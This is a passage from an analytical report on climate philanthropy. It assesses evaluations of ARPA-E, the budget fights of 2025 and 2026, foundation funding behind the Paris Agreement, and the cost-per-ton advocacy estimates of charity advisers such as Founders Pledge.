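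These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar teams did without ARPA-E. The committee did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits because the data weren't available, and energy technologies usually take decades to reach the market. The committee's membership also raises a question about its independence. Three of the eighteen members listed in the National Academies volume, Maxine Savitz, Charles Shank and John Wall, had helped with the 2010 report that recommended $1 billion a year for ARPA-E, and Savitz had chaired its technical reviewers. Because they were a minority and outside experts reviewed the draft, this overlap is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the findings.

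In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) provided the missing comparison between start-ups that ARPA-E funded and those it did not. Their data covered 1,287 American clean technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010, including 25 that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They compared the 25 with promising applicants that ARPA-E had rejected, companies funded by another Energy Department office, and the rest of the industry. Their regressions controlled for each company's age and field, and for the patents and venture capital it already had.

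The ARPA-E companies later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies. In a smaller sample of 238 closely matched firms, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 3.2 times. But the ARPA-E companies had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, surviving, or being acquired or going public. This could be because there were only 25 of them. The estimate for venture capital is compatible with anything from 30 percent less than similar companies to five times as much.

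Companies funded by ARPA-E did much better in business than the applicants it rejected. But the rejected applicants had done unusually badly, raising venture capital at only about a tenth of the rate of comparable companies elsewhere in the industry. ARPA-E may attract risky companies and bring them up to the average with its grants, or its staff may be good at spotting the better applicants. Goldstein and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, because the agency doesn't award grants at random.

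Two of the same researchers had also co-written a more optimistic paper for ITIF a month earlier. *Collaboration Between Start-Ups and Federal Agencies* (Surana, Doblinger and Diaz Anadon, 2020) argued that partnerships with government help climate start-ups get patents and financing more than similar partnerships with companies or universities do. This claim covers many kinds of federal partnership, so it can be true even if ARPA-E's grants did little for a company's business prospects.

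The choice of comparison group matters for the second National Academies review, which Congress ordered in the Energy Act. The Academies' announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), reports that companies with awards gained more patents and funding than rejected applicants. If these rejected applicants resemble those of 2010, part of the gap exists because they were weaker companies to begin with.

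According to the new review, ARPA-E has given $4.2 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which have led to at least 173 companies that have raised $15.2 billion from private investors (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). That is about $3.60 of private money per public dollar. The Association of American Universities (2026) uses the same totals to argue for the agency. But 56 percent of the ARPA-E companies in Goldstein's sample had raised venture capital before their award, so some of the later money would surely have come anyway.

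Results vary widely among the companies ARPA-E has funded. Grist reports that ARPA-E supported the geothermal company Fervo as early as 2019, and that Fervo went public in 2026 after successful demonstrations. ARPA-E also funded the battery company Natron, which planned a $1.4 billion factory but failed to find investors and closed. A few large successes could justify the whole $4.2 billion, as with solar power, but it is too early to tell whether ARPA-E has funded one.

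### Who defended the agency?

The first Trump administration proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by 93 percent in 2017, according to Inside Climate News, arguing that private companies were better placed to do the agency's work. Congress refused, and the budget grew from $306 million that year to $460 million by 2024.

Donors paid for some of ARPA-E's defence. The American Energy Innovation Council and the Bipartisan Policy Center kept advocating for the agency, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped fund the 2017 review, which appeared a few months after the proposed cut. But ARPA-E also had defenders who needed no foundation money. Its grants go to universities and companies in nearly every state, and universities lobby for their own research funding. From 2015 until he retired, Alexander, who had requested the original study, chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the Energy Department's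 budget. He would very likely have protected ARPA-E even without a report from a donor-funded group.

Kang's finding that opponents of a proposal have the advantage may help explain why advocates failed for fifteen years to get ARPA-E anywhere near $1 billion, and why two attempts to close it or drastically shrink it also failed. If an existing budget is easy to defend, a donor's campaign to defend it will probably succeed, but the budget would probably have survived without the campaign.

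Defending an existing research budget can still be a good use of a donor's money. For 2026, the administration proposed cutting ARPA-E from $460 million to $200 million (Department of Energy, *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, 2025). Congress gave it $350 million, according to a table by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Suppose donors spend $2 million on a campaign each time Congress restores $150 million in this way. If ARPA-E's dollars do as much good as the donors', the campaigns break even when one in 75 is decisive. No one has shown that donors' campaigns were decisive even that often.

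### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

ARPA-E's budget was cut by 24 percent for 2026, more than most of the Energy Department's research. Federal energy research as a whole fell by only 2.6 percent, although the president had proposed a 32.5 percent cut, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Congress slightly increased funding for nuclear energy and for the department's Office of Science, which pays for basic research. The administration had asked for large cuts to both.

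The deepest cuts were in technologies that the administration disliked. It had requested no research money for wind, solar or hydrogen. The final cuts were 31 percent for solar, 27 percent for wind and 6 percent for hydrogen, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. Congress softened the overall reduction by moving money from the 2021 infrastructure law into the annual budget. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, puts the transfers at nearly $5.2 billion. So the research budget stayed stable in 2026 partly because Congress used money that it had set aside for other projects and can't use again.

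A vote in Congress also doesn't guarantee that the department will spend the money as before. For 2025, Congress left most of the department's accounts at their 2024 level, but the Congressional Research Service found that the department's spending plan cut wind, solar and hydrogen research from $625 million to $108 million. The EFI Foundation's *DOE's 2025 in Review* (2026) reports that the department cancelled hundreds of projects that year and invited very few new proposals.

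The department also lost many of the people who run its grants. In *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*, the Federation of American Scientists used federal personnel records to track 18 occupations critical to managing awards, and warned that the department would struggle to turn its budget into results unless it rebuilt that workforce. This kind of damage can outlast a budget cut. One of ARPA-E's defenders had already told Roll Call's *Energy* (2012) that a single bad year could ruin the agency: "If you lose them, then the whole program goes away."

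Donors responded quickly to staff shortages at the Energy Department. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, funded work to document them. Its *Reducing climate damage* lists $2 million in grants, starting in April 2025, to the EFI Foundation, a think tank led by the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz. Founders Pledge calls the result the first quantitative assessment of the shortages. It also sponsored the EFI Foundation's review of the department's year. News organisations used the staffing data widely, which suggests that the grants met a real need, but Founders Pledge doesn't show that they saved any jobs or money.

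ARPA-E was still awarding new grants in summer 2026, including for fusion and long-duration energy storage. By then, the administration had again asked Congress to cut the agency's budget, this time by almost half.

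## European funders and the Paris Agreement

While American executives were asking Congress for research money, another group of donors tried again to get nearly two hundred governments to agree on a climate treaty, after failing at Copenhagen. The governments reached an agreement in Paris in December 2015. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years. Several large foundations had promoted this design for years, and people still argue about whether they helped to win the treaty or mainly helped to drown out those who wanted a tougher one.

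European funders played a larger part in the Paris Agreement than in most of the campaigns covered so far. The European Climate Foundation (ECF) started in early 2008 as a "foundation of foundations", passing on money from other donors. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) in London spends a fortune made in finance. The Oak Foundation in Geneva, whose money came from duty-free shops, had helped commission Design to Win.

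The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *European Climate Foundation* (2015) lists a three-year, $33 million grant to ECF in February 2015. The plans for that grant mostly concerned European electricity and car standards, so not all of it should be counted as money for the Paris summit.

### Why the funders preferred pledges

Much of what outsiders know about the preparations comes from Edouard Morena, a political scientist in Paris and a critic of the funders. His article *The climate brokers* (Morena, 2020; reprinted in Aykut and Maertens, 2023) shows that the funders had favoured national pledges even before Copenhagen. ClimateWorks and its partners ran a project called Catalyst, which used McKinsey's analysis and an informal network of about 150 negotiators, officials, executives and experts. Catalyst helped twelve countries, including China, India and Ethiopia, write plans for growth with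 lower emissions. It also backed a deal with a shared long-term goal and regular pressure on each country to do more.

This design was meant to let the United States join without Senate ratification. The Senate had made clear that it would not ratify a treaty like the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries only. Ratification takes a two-thirds majority, which is harder to get than the sixty votes that cap and trade needed. If governments choose their own targets, and the targets are not legally binding, a president can join without asking the Senate. China and India can also take part without accepting a limit written by others.

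Governments may promise very little under this approach. The funders' answer was to make them submit new pledges on a fixed schedule, report what they had done and face comparison with their neighbours. The first pledges could then be weak, as long as later ones were stronger.

After Copenhagen, the funders concluded that they had the right deal but had neglected the politics. In a 2011 strategy paper quoted by Morena, the ECF admitted that its focus on "the technicalities of good policy" had led it to underestimate politics. This lesson was convenient because it let the funders keep their plan and change only how they promoted it. It was also partly true, since governments adopted most of the substance of the Copenhagen accord a year later in Cancún.

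### The International Policies and Politics Initiative

According to *Do Philanthropists Actually Love the Planet?* (Morena, 2018), the funders set up the International Policies and Politics Initiative (IPPI) in 2013 to coordinate their grants on climate diplomacy. Jennifer Morgan of the World Resources Institute, a Washington research group, led the strategy. The work had three strands: advocacy for stronger climate policy within important countries, a communications campaign before the summit, and work on the treaty itself.

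IPPI was a loose platform, and Morena gives neither a full list of members nor a total budget. The backers of one of its main projects were CIFF, ClimateWorks, Hewlett, Oak, the Danish Villum Foundation and Avaaz, an online campaign group.

Morena also cites an estimate that five foundations supplied about 70 percent of the $350 million to $450 million that philanthropy gave to cutting emissions in 2012, and says four of the five funded IPPI. The five foundations' share, between $245 million and $315 million, covers all their work on cutting emissions, and diplomacy can only have been part of that. The estimate is also rough, because Morena's note names six foundations instead of five, and one of them, the Energy Foundation, was passing on money from some of the others.

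### What the grants paid for

The work on the treaty text went through ACT2015, a consortium of experts from rich and poor countries that the World Resources Institute coordinated from early 2014. The consortium published papers on what the agreement should contain, and in 2015 Sebastian Oberthür, Antonio La Viña and Morgan wrote suggested wording for the legal text. This was an inexpensive way to help negotiators who had to propose clauses at short notice.

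For communications, Morgan and Liz Gallagher launched the Climate Briefing Service in late 2014. It sent regular briefs to selected campaign groups, think tanks and foundations, and organised calls where these groups agreed on priorities. A second body, the Global Strategic Communications Council, supplied press specialists in many countries. IPPI's communications staff also worked with the UN's panel of climate scientists on summaries, press interviews and "rebuttal lines" for its 2014 report. They wanted the public to hear about the opportunities in cutting emissions as well as the costs.

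IPPI also backed a joint effort by two research groups to assess the targets of eight large emitters, including China, the United States and the EU. It promoted "green growth" to companies and investors, which fitted a wider attempt to bring companies and cities into the UN process. GGCA's *Memorandum to funders on sub/non-state climate action* (2017) traces that attempt from a UN summit for chief executives and mayors in 2014 to Paris, where the collection of voluntary promises became a "fourth pillar" of the conference. GGCA was writing to funders, so it had a reason to present such work as important.

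There is less evidence that funders supported vulnerable countries' own negotiators. Morena describes analysis for developing countries, and experts from those countries taking part in ACT2015, but no large programme to pay for delegations from small island states. Such a programme might have been valuable, because a small country may send only a handful of people to a summit where dozens of meetings run at once.

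### How much of the treaty came from this work?

The treaty contains most of what ACT2015 asked for. The table compares the two and lists some of the governments that wanted the same things.

| ACT2015's request | What the treaty says | Governments that also wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| A long-term goal for emissions | A balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century | EU, small island states |
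| A long-term goal for adaptation | A general goal without a number | African countries |
| New commitments every five years on emissions, adaptation and support for poorer countries | New emission pledges and a joint review every five years, but no matching cycle of finance pledges | EU, small island states |
| Strong rules on reporting | One reporting system, with flexibility for poorer countries | United States, EU |

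The close match is weak evidence of influence, because every request in the table had powerful supporters among governments, and experts who want to be useful tend to ask for things they think governments might accept. The most important step before the summit was probably the November 2014 joint announcement, in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping set out targets for their countries. Foundations had paid for years of policy work in both countries, but the two presidents also had their own reasons for making the announcement.

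The funders disagree about how much credit to take. In a paper quoted by Morena, ECF wrote soon after the summit that climate philanthropy had "helped to lay the basis for the outcome", but warned against overstating its role. Larry Kramer of Hewlett later called climate funders "one of the most successful philanthropic movements in history". Morena's view is closer to ECF's. The Philanthropist's *Book Review* (2019) notes that he admits how hard it is to show that the foundations' actions affected the results of the talks.

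No one has produced a convincing estimate of how likely a similar treaty was without the grants.

### Did the funders narrow the debate?

*The Price of Climate Action* (Morena, 2016) argues that the funders narrowed what civil society asked for. A few foundations with similar views supplied most of the money, and many campaign groups couldn't work without it. Groups that wanted binding targets, or wanted rich countries to pay for their past emissions, therefore had a reason to keep quiet or ask for less. IPPI's communications work then presented national pledges as the only realistic deal.

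Morena's best evidence is a Climate Briefing Service paper from November 2015 on who could undermine a strong agreement. He reads it as treating "climate idealists", frustrated by the lack of ambition, as no less dangerous than people who denied climate change. An unnamed campaigner told him that IPPI was "monopolising the funding streams". Morena also reports an attempt to stop the climate scientist Kevin Anderson, who doubted that the pledges were compatible with a 1.5-degree goal, from speaking at a press conference in Paris. Anderson later wrote that scientists had felt a "fear of reprisals and reduced funding".

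The briefing paper is stronger evidence than the anonymous interviews because it is dated and comes from inside the campaign, though the anonymity is understandable, since people who depend on a funder will rarely criticise it by name. Morena does not compare what the same groups demanded before and after they received grants, which would be a better test.

Some groups clearly kept their own views. Friends of the Earth International's *Annual and financial reports 2015* calls Paris "an unparalleled failure for people and for nature", although Morena lists Friends of the Earth among the networks that rely at least partly on philanthropy. The *Annual Report 2015* (2016) of CAN Europe, a large network of campaign groups, says the treaty's objectives reflect "the clear demands of our network". That could mean that the campaigners got what they wanted, or that they had learned to demand only what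 they could get.

The funders reject the charge that they built the treaty around American interests. Morena's view is that the question was always how to get the United States on board. When a journalist put this to Charlotte Pera of ClimateWorks, she replied, "I never think about that," according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*. Her answer is hard to reconcile with the history of the pledge design, though the pledges were designed before she arrived. George Polk, a former ECF chairman, made the better defence that foundations don't face elections, so they can keep working on a policy when governments change.

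The funders could also point out that Kyoto had binding targets and the United States never ratified it. EDGE Funders, a network of progressive donors with little sympathy for IPPI's approach, thought Paris was "probably the best globally achievable deal possible" but fell dramatically short of what was needed. The funders probably did narrow what well-funded groups said in 2015, but a louder demand for binding targets is less likely to have produced a stronger treaty. The harm may have come later, when the treaty, which relies on public pressure, needed independent groups to apply that pressure.

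### Projected warming since 2015

As evidence of success, Kramer said that the world had been heading for 5 to 6 degrees of warming in 2007 and was now heading for 2.7 to 3.2. The first range describes a world with little climate policy, while the second includes what governments had, in his words, "pledged". A fair comparison would use either pledges or policies already in force for both dates.

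When governments met in Paris, their pledges implied warming of about 3 to 3.5 degrees this century, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual Emissions Gap reports. The 2024 report projected 2.6 to 2.8 degrees if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 3.1 degrees under current policies. The 2025 report lowered those figures to 2.3 to 2.5 degrees and 2.8 degrees. But changes in method account for about 0.1 degrees of that one-year improvement, and the American withdrawal from the agreement will cancel about another 0.1.

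The Paris Agreement isn't responsible for the whole fall since 2015. Solar panels and batteries were already getting much cheaper before the treaty, and China promoted electric cars partly to build an industry and reduce oil imports. VoxEU's *Towards a workable and effective climate regime* (2015), written by economists just before the summit, said that success would depend on carbon prices, a massive increase in energy research, finance and help for vulnerable countries. The treaty requires no carbon price and no research budget, and the United States fell well short of its separate Mission Innovation pledge.

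Even a small share of the credit could justify the grants. Suppose the treaty caused a tenth of a 0.8-degree fall, and the funders raised the chance of getting the treaty by 5 percentage points. The grants' expected effect would be 0.004 degrees, or roughly 9 billion tons of carbon dioxide. If the funders spent $500 million, each ton cost them about 6 cents. These inputs are invented, and the result leaves out what society paid to cut the emissions. If the treaty would have been much the same without the grants, their effect is close to zero.

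### The second American withdrawal

The feature that let Obama join without the Senate's approval also let Donald Trump leave without it. After Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, Michael Bloomberg promised that his foundation would cover the $15 million that the UN climate secretariat stood to lose. He also helped start a coalition of American cities, states and companies that promised to meet the national target. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. By then he had also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 climate convention that the Paris Agreement is based on, which could make it harder for a later president to rejoin.

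No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the second US withdrawal took effect, so the treaty has survived better than Kyoto's critics might have expected. Its five-year cycle for setting new targets has worked less well. By the end of September 2025, months after the deadline, only about 60 countries, with 63 percent of emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035. A schedule can get governments to revisit their targets, but those that submit late or promise little face no penalty.

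Laurence Tubiana, France's lead negotiator in Paris, went on to run the European Climate Foundation (ECF) for a decade. In its *Annual Report 2025*, she writes that progress will increasingly come from coalitions of willing countries instead of "uniform global alignment". ECF has adapted by, for example, hosting a task force on new taxes to pay for climate work. Eight countries formed a group in July 2025 to tax premium flyers and private jets, and the group had grown to thirteen by the UN summit in Brazil that November.

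Most of ECF's money now goes to work within Europe. ECF spent €171 million in 2025, not counting the separate platforms it hosts, and made 959 grants to 631 organisations. International work received €20.7 million, or about 12 percent. The largest programme, at €33 million, supports climate policy in the EU and its member countries, where ECF's partners spent much of the year defending existing laws. They didn't always succeed. In December the European Commission proposed replacing its planned ban on new fossil fuel cars from 2035 with a 90 percent cut in their emissions.

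## Charity advisers who recommend advocacy for neglected technologies

The foundations behind the Paris campaign employ staff to choose their grantees. Most donors have no staff, but from about 2018 they could turn to Founders Pledge, Giving Green and Let's Fund for advice. These small organisations have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good. All three mainly recommended policy advocacy over technology development, and they especially favoured advocacy for technologies that other climate donors ignored.

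### Three advisers and their criteria

Effective altruists who cared about the climate had long favoured Cool Earth, a charity that protects rainforest. In 2018 Founders Pledge ranked the Clean Air Task Force and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations above it, as Cool Earth acknowledged on its website. The Coalition is an intergovernmental body that campaigns for payments to countries that preserve their forests. The announcement, *New research on effective climate charities*, noted that both groups work on policy.

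Founders Pledge first scored different kinds of climate work, according to *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN*, a review by another charity adviser, SoGive. Founders Pledge then looked within the top four for organisations with a good track record, cost-effective plans, strong management and room to use more money. By the time of its *Climate change report* (2020), it had narrowed its strategy to advocacy for innovation in neglected low-carbon technologies.

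Giving Green, which began publishing recommendations around 2020, compares approaches by scale, feasibility and need for funding. It also chose the Clean Air Task Force. The Clean Air Task Force's *Rated Top Climate Charity by Founders Pledge* quotes Giving Green's praise for the group's record of national policy wins, some of them bipartisan, and its focus on fairly neglected issues. Giving Green's early list included the education fund of the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign group, but later lists left it out.

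Let's Fund, a crowdfunding project run by the researcher Hauke Hillebrandt, looked for a climate policy that was important, neglected and achievable. It chose larger public budgets for clean energy research and raised money for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which campaigns for them.

### How Founders Pledge reasons

Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) make the argument most fully in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*. Using 28 scenarios weighted by plausibility, they expect the United States, the European Union and Britain to produce about 20 percent of emissions this century. They think donors can directly affect even less than that, because some of these governments already have binding targets. If a country is going to meet its target anyway, a charity that insulates more houses there only makes the target easier to reach.

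Foundations nevertheless aimed about 45 percent of their climate money at the United States and Europe. Ackva and colleagues compare each region's emissions with its spending on clean energy research, and the comparison weakens the case for moving most of that money to Asia and Africa.

| | United States | European Union | China | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clean energy research spending | 35% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
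| Share of emissions this century | 12% | 7% | 25% | 56% |

An American emissions standard doesn't apply in India, but an Indian company will buy an American technology if it is cheap enough. In the authors' rough illustration, if better innovation avoided an extra 100 billion tons of emissions and each region contributed in proportion to its share of research, European innovation policy would account for 20 billion tons, or about five years of the EU's own emissions.

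The table probably understates China's importance, because research budgets don't measure how much its factories lowered the price of solar panels. But the main point still holds, since German subsidies cut far more emissions abroad than in Germany.

The next step is to look for technologies that get little money. Large new donors had recently entered the field, including Jeff Bezos, who pledged $10 billion, but much of the new money went to renewable power, forests and popular campaign groups. About 2 percent of climate philanthropy went to cutting industrial emissions, although steel and cement are among the hardest products to make without emissions. Founders Pledge therefore favoured carbon capture, carbon removal, advanced nuclear reactors and very deep geothermal wells. Ackva and colleagues estimate that choosing a neglected area can make a donation ten times more likely to fund something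 that would not otherwise have happened.

The advisers also argue that, whatever other donors do, a donor should back technologies that would be useful if warming is severe, because climate damage rises faster than temperature. In the economic model they use, damage grows about fivefold between 1.5 and 3 degrees of warming and another eightfold between 3 and 6 degrees. They give the most optimistic emissions scenario a 9.5 percent chance and the most pessimistic a 3 percent chance, but they calculate that a little extra warming does 28 times as much harm in the pessimistic one. Weighted by probability, the expected harm from that extra warming is almost nine times as large in the pessimistic scenario. If that scenario happens, wind, solar and climate diplomacy will probably have fallen short. This makes nuclear power and carbon capture a kind of insurance, worth some money even to a donor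 who expects renewables to provide most of the emissions cuts.

The last step is advocacy. In 2021 the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on the climate and philanthropy about $10 billion, so there was about $100 to influence for every dollar donated. That ratio doesn't measure how easily anyone can redirect the money, and the leverage formula at the start had the same problem. Ackva and colleagues also argue that donors neglect advocacy because its results are hard to see, and that much private investment depends on public money or rules coming first.

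This is why the advisers seldom recommend paying for technology directly. A few million dollars will not build a reactor or a carbon capture plant, but it is a large sum for a group that lobbies for public money to build one. The advisers make exceptions when a small amount of technical work can help a whole industry. In January 2023, Founders Pledge advised a donor to give $1.8 million to Project InnerSpace to map underground heat, according to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund* page.

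Giving Green has recommended Project InnerSpace too, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and pays for laboratory research on them. The institute has awarded more than $24 million to 129 research projects, which then attracted another $75 million, according to Charity Navigator's *Climate Change Fund Impact Overview*, an AI-generated summary for donors. That is a little over $3 for each dollar awarded, far less than the advisers hope to get from advocacy, but the money went to identifiable projects. The advisers' hopes for advocacy rest on estimates like the one below.

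### The price of a ton

Founders Pledge's best-known calculation concerns 45Q, a federal tax credit for companies that capture carbon dioxide and store it. In 2018 Congress made the credit much more generous, after a campaign in which the Clean Air Task Force had a leading part. Ackva and colleagues use four assumptions that they consider very cautious:

- The campaign cost about $4 million.
- There was a 5 percent chance that Congress would not have acted when it did without the Clean Air Task Force.
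- In that case, Congress would have passed the same reform two years later.
- There was a 50 percent chance that the credit would have any effect on carbon capture.

The advisers took the credit's expected effect from a modelling study of American power plants. Their guide does not give the tonnage, but their answer implies about 49 million tons a year.

expected tons = 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 years × 49 million = 2.45 million

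cost per ton = $4 million ÷ 2.45 million = $1.63

The least certain inputs are the Clean Air Task Force's role, the length of the delay and the tonnage. Changing them changes the answer substantially.

| Inputs | Cost per ton |
|---|---|
| As published | $1.63 |
| 80% chance that the group was decisive | $0.10 |
| 1% chance that the group was decisive | $8.16 |
| Reform would have come six months later, not two years | $6.53 |
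| Credit captures 4.9 million tons a year | $16.33 |
| All three pessimistic changes together | $327 |

The 80 percent row is not absurd, since one person whom Founders Pledge interviewed thought the bill would very probably not have existed without the Clean Air Task Force. The low tonnage isn't absurd either, because 49 million tons a year is about what all the world's carbon capture plants can handle today. The Clean Air Task Force also supplied the figure for its own costs and published the study of the credit's effects. Ackva and colleagues say they allowed for possible errors in the study by giving the credit a 50 percent chance of doing nothing. That only doubles the cost per ton, whereas a tonnage ten times too high would require a tenfold increase.

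They then extend the estimate to the rest of the world, because the strategy was meant to make the technology cheaper abroad. They assume that carbon capture gets 10 percent cheaper each time total capacity doubles. At that rate, the cost halves after 6.6 doublings, as capacity grows from one 240-megawatt plant to about 23,000 megawatts. They expected the tax credit to produce this growth by 2030. They also assume that halving the cost would lead the world to build 10 percent of the carbon capture found in typical scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

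This reduces the cost to $0.11 a ton, which implies about 730 million tons a year, or fifteen times what the world's plants can now capture. If cheaper equipment led to 1 percent of the scenario level instead of 10, the cost would be $1.10. Ackva and colleagues promised to use a lower learning rate of 8 percent in their next version, which would make the cost of carbon capture fall by 42 percent instead of half for the same growth in capacity. They were right to expect no real difference to the conclusion, because the other inputs are much less certain.

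Finally, they assume that the group's average project is a tenth as cost-effective as the tax credit campaign, which gives a "conservative guess" of about $1 a ton. This is the top of the 2018 report's range of $0.10 to $1.

These prices exclude what society pays, as did the earlier figures for the state renewable standards. After the 2018 reform, 45Q offered up to $50 of taxpayers' money for each ton stored underground.

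### Is it enough to be roughly right?

Ackva and colleagues agree that a price of a few cents a ton looks like a "silly marketing pitch", and they write that "these estimates are clearly wrong." They think the true cost of avoiding a ton through advocacy could be anywhere from a tenth of a cent to $10. But they argue that donors don't need the exact figure, only to know that advocacy beats alternatives such as carbon offsets, which pay directly for things like planting trees. Because governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the climate, some of it badly, Ackva and colleagues find it very hard to believe that no advocate could do better than an offset.

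This is a fair answer for someone choosing between offsets and a good advocacy group, as long as the errors don't all point the same way. SoGive mentions about $20 a ton as the price of other large-scale ways to cut emissions. The published estimate is much lower, and remains so after any one of the three pessimistic changes, but it is no longer lower after all three. The ranking therefore depends on the same uncertain inputs as the price.

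In *An update to our thinking on climate change*, a talk for effective altruists, Ackva compares donations with changes in lifestyle. A person who switches to an electric car and inspires ten others to do so saves about 20 tons of emissions. A $1,000 donation avoids 1,000 tons at $1 a ton, but only about 3 tons at $327 a ton.

Choosing between two advocacy groups is harder. If the cost of each could be ten times higher or lower than estimated, an adviser can't tell from the estimates which is better and has to rely on judgement about people and politics. Founders Pledge seems to have accepted this, as its guide relies mainly on general reasons to expect a high impact, such as neglect and global spillovers, and puts the calculation in an appendix.

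### Who gets the credit?

In late 2020, right after Joe Biden's election, Founders Pledge gave $850,000 to the Clean Air Task Force and $400,000 to Carbon180, which campaigns for removing carbon dioxide from the air. A year later Ackva and colleagues reported that the new infrastructure law contained $30 billion for clean energy provisions that the Clean Air Task Force had championed, and $3.5 billion for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, which Carbon180 had wanted. They thought it "plausible" that the two groups had a significant effect and promised a more rigorous review.

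Many others wanted the same provisions, including the business leaders and think tanks that had campaigned for energy research since 2010. Founders Pledge responds that these technologies had few strong supporters on the political left, so each credible one mattered more. It makes this argument even for carbon capture, which the fossil fuel industry supports, because an oil company can't easily persuade an environmentally minded Democrat. This is a good reason to think the groups helped, but we can't tell from it whether they added $30 billion or $30 million.

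From April 2025 Founders Pledge gave $1.2 million to the EU Climate Innovation Hub, which coordinates European groups that campaign for clean technology. Founders Pledge's report on that year, *Meeting the Moment*, states that the grant had already begun to produce results, and cites two European Commission plans that matched many of the Hub's priorities. The Commission published both plans in February, about two months before the grant started, so the grant did not influence them, though the Hub's members may well have.

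SoGive found a different problem with the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, the other group recommended in 2018. The coalition had helped to create REDD+, a United Nations scheme that offers forest countries about $5 for each ton of emissions they avoid. By the scheme's count, countries had avoided 6.3 billion tons by 2017, but a UN database showed payments for only about 4 percent of that amount. At $5 a ton, those payments came to about $1.3 billion, well below the $5 billion assumed in Founders Pledge's pessimistic case. More than 90 percent of the avoided emissions were in Brazil, whose new government was losing interest in the scheme.

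SoGive also objected that the calculation assumed the money for forests would otherwise have done nothing, when governments might have taken it from other climate projects or foreign aid. The same objection applies to any estimate, including the one for 45Q, that counts what an advocate wins but ignores what the money would otherwise have paid for. The coalition strongly disagreed with SoGive and pointed to new pledges and payments outside the database. SoGive still considered the coalition a good choice, though overrated, and was more confident in the Clean Air Task Force. Founders Pledge has since moved away from forests, and the coalition does not appear on its map of grants for 2020 to 2025.

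### Neglected for a reason?

Donors may ignore a technology because they are prejudiced against it or because it isn't very good. So before calling a technology neglected, Ackva and colleagues look for a bias that explains its lack of money, such as environmentalists' long-standing hostility to nuclear power, and check that independent experts think it is important.

Nuclear power passes both tests but could still be a poor bet. The Vogtle plant was finished late and over budget, so donors would want to know why advocacy would make the next reactors cheaper. Donors who have noticed only the hostility to nuclear power will overlook this question and expect easy gains.

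Founders Pledge replies that it doesn't need every technology to succeed. To deal with existing coal plants, for instance, it has backed carbon capture, new reactors and geothermal heat, and it expects some to fail. Ackva and colleagues point out that wind and solar power looked expensive and marginal in the late 1990s, when an advocate could have made a large difference.

But the record of solar power and carbon capture suggests that public money works better on mass-produced products than on large plants built one at a time. If so, the bets on reactors and carbon capture are less independent than they look. Geothermal power has done better lately, but Founders Pledge's grants for it are too small and too recent to explain much of that.

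### Defending institutions and courting the right

Most of the advisers' early successes came from Washington, which left their strategy exposed to American elections. Founders Pledge saw part of this danger in 2021, when it expected opportunities in the United States to shrink after the 2022 midterms. That year it started a $4 million grant to help the Clean Air Task Force expand into China, India and other regions, according to its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*. In late 2023 it also began funding the "ecoright", its term for American conservative groups that support clean energy.

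Donald Trump's return tested the strategy more severely. In January 2025 Founders Pledge published recommendations that assumed federal agencies would stay intact and Congress would keep control of spending. Founders Pledge held back some larger grants because, it admits, the new administration quickly put both assumptions in doubt. Its work in the first half of the year was mostly defensive. Besides the research on Energy Department staffing, it gave $3.5 million to keep a policy team together after Breakthrough Energy closed its own, and $1 million to protect the department's Loan Programs Office, which lends to large energy projects that banks consider too risky.

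The $1 million went to DEPLOY/US, which used it to coordinate eight conservative nonprofits. In its budget law that July, Congress kept the office and added a new lending programme with $1 billion. Founders Pledge counts this as a success for the grant. Conservative groups were probably well suited to persuading a Republican Congress, but Trump's energy secretary also praised the office, so it might have survived without them.

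The largest grant that Founders Pledge's climate fund made in 2025, $22.8 million, also went through DEPLOY/US. That was nearly three-fifths of the $38.8 million the fund granted that year, but only $7 million of the grant was for innovation policy. The rest covers areas such as faster permitting, trade policy and building up conservative organisations over several years. Founders Pledge estimates that all right-of-centre climate and clean energy groups together had been receiving only about $30 million a year.

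In effect, Founders Pledge now applies the neglect argument to political movements as well as technologies. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists underinvestment "outside the progressive bubble" among the climate community's failures. It gives the heads of DEPLOY/US and the Clean Air Task Force as examples of leaders who got it right, and Founders Pledge funds both organizations. The case for a broader coalition is sensible, since laws that only one party supports are easy to repeal. But no one yet knows whether funding conservative groups changes how Republicans vote, and the results may take years to appear.

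Some of the older strategy continued. Clean Tomorrow, a policy group, received $450,000 for a report in which it asked Congress for $25 billion a year in Energy Department research by 2030, the same figure campaigners had asked for in 2010 and 2020. Quantified Carbon received $5 million to work out how Asian coal plants could switch to cleaner sources of heat.

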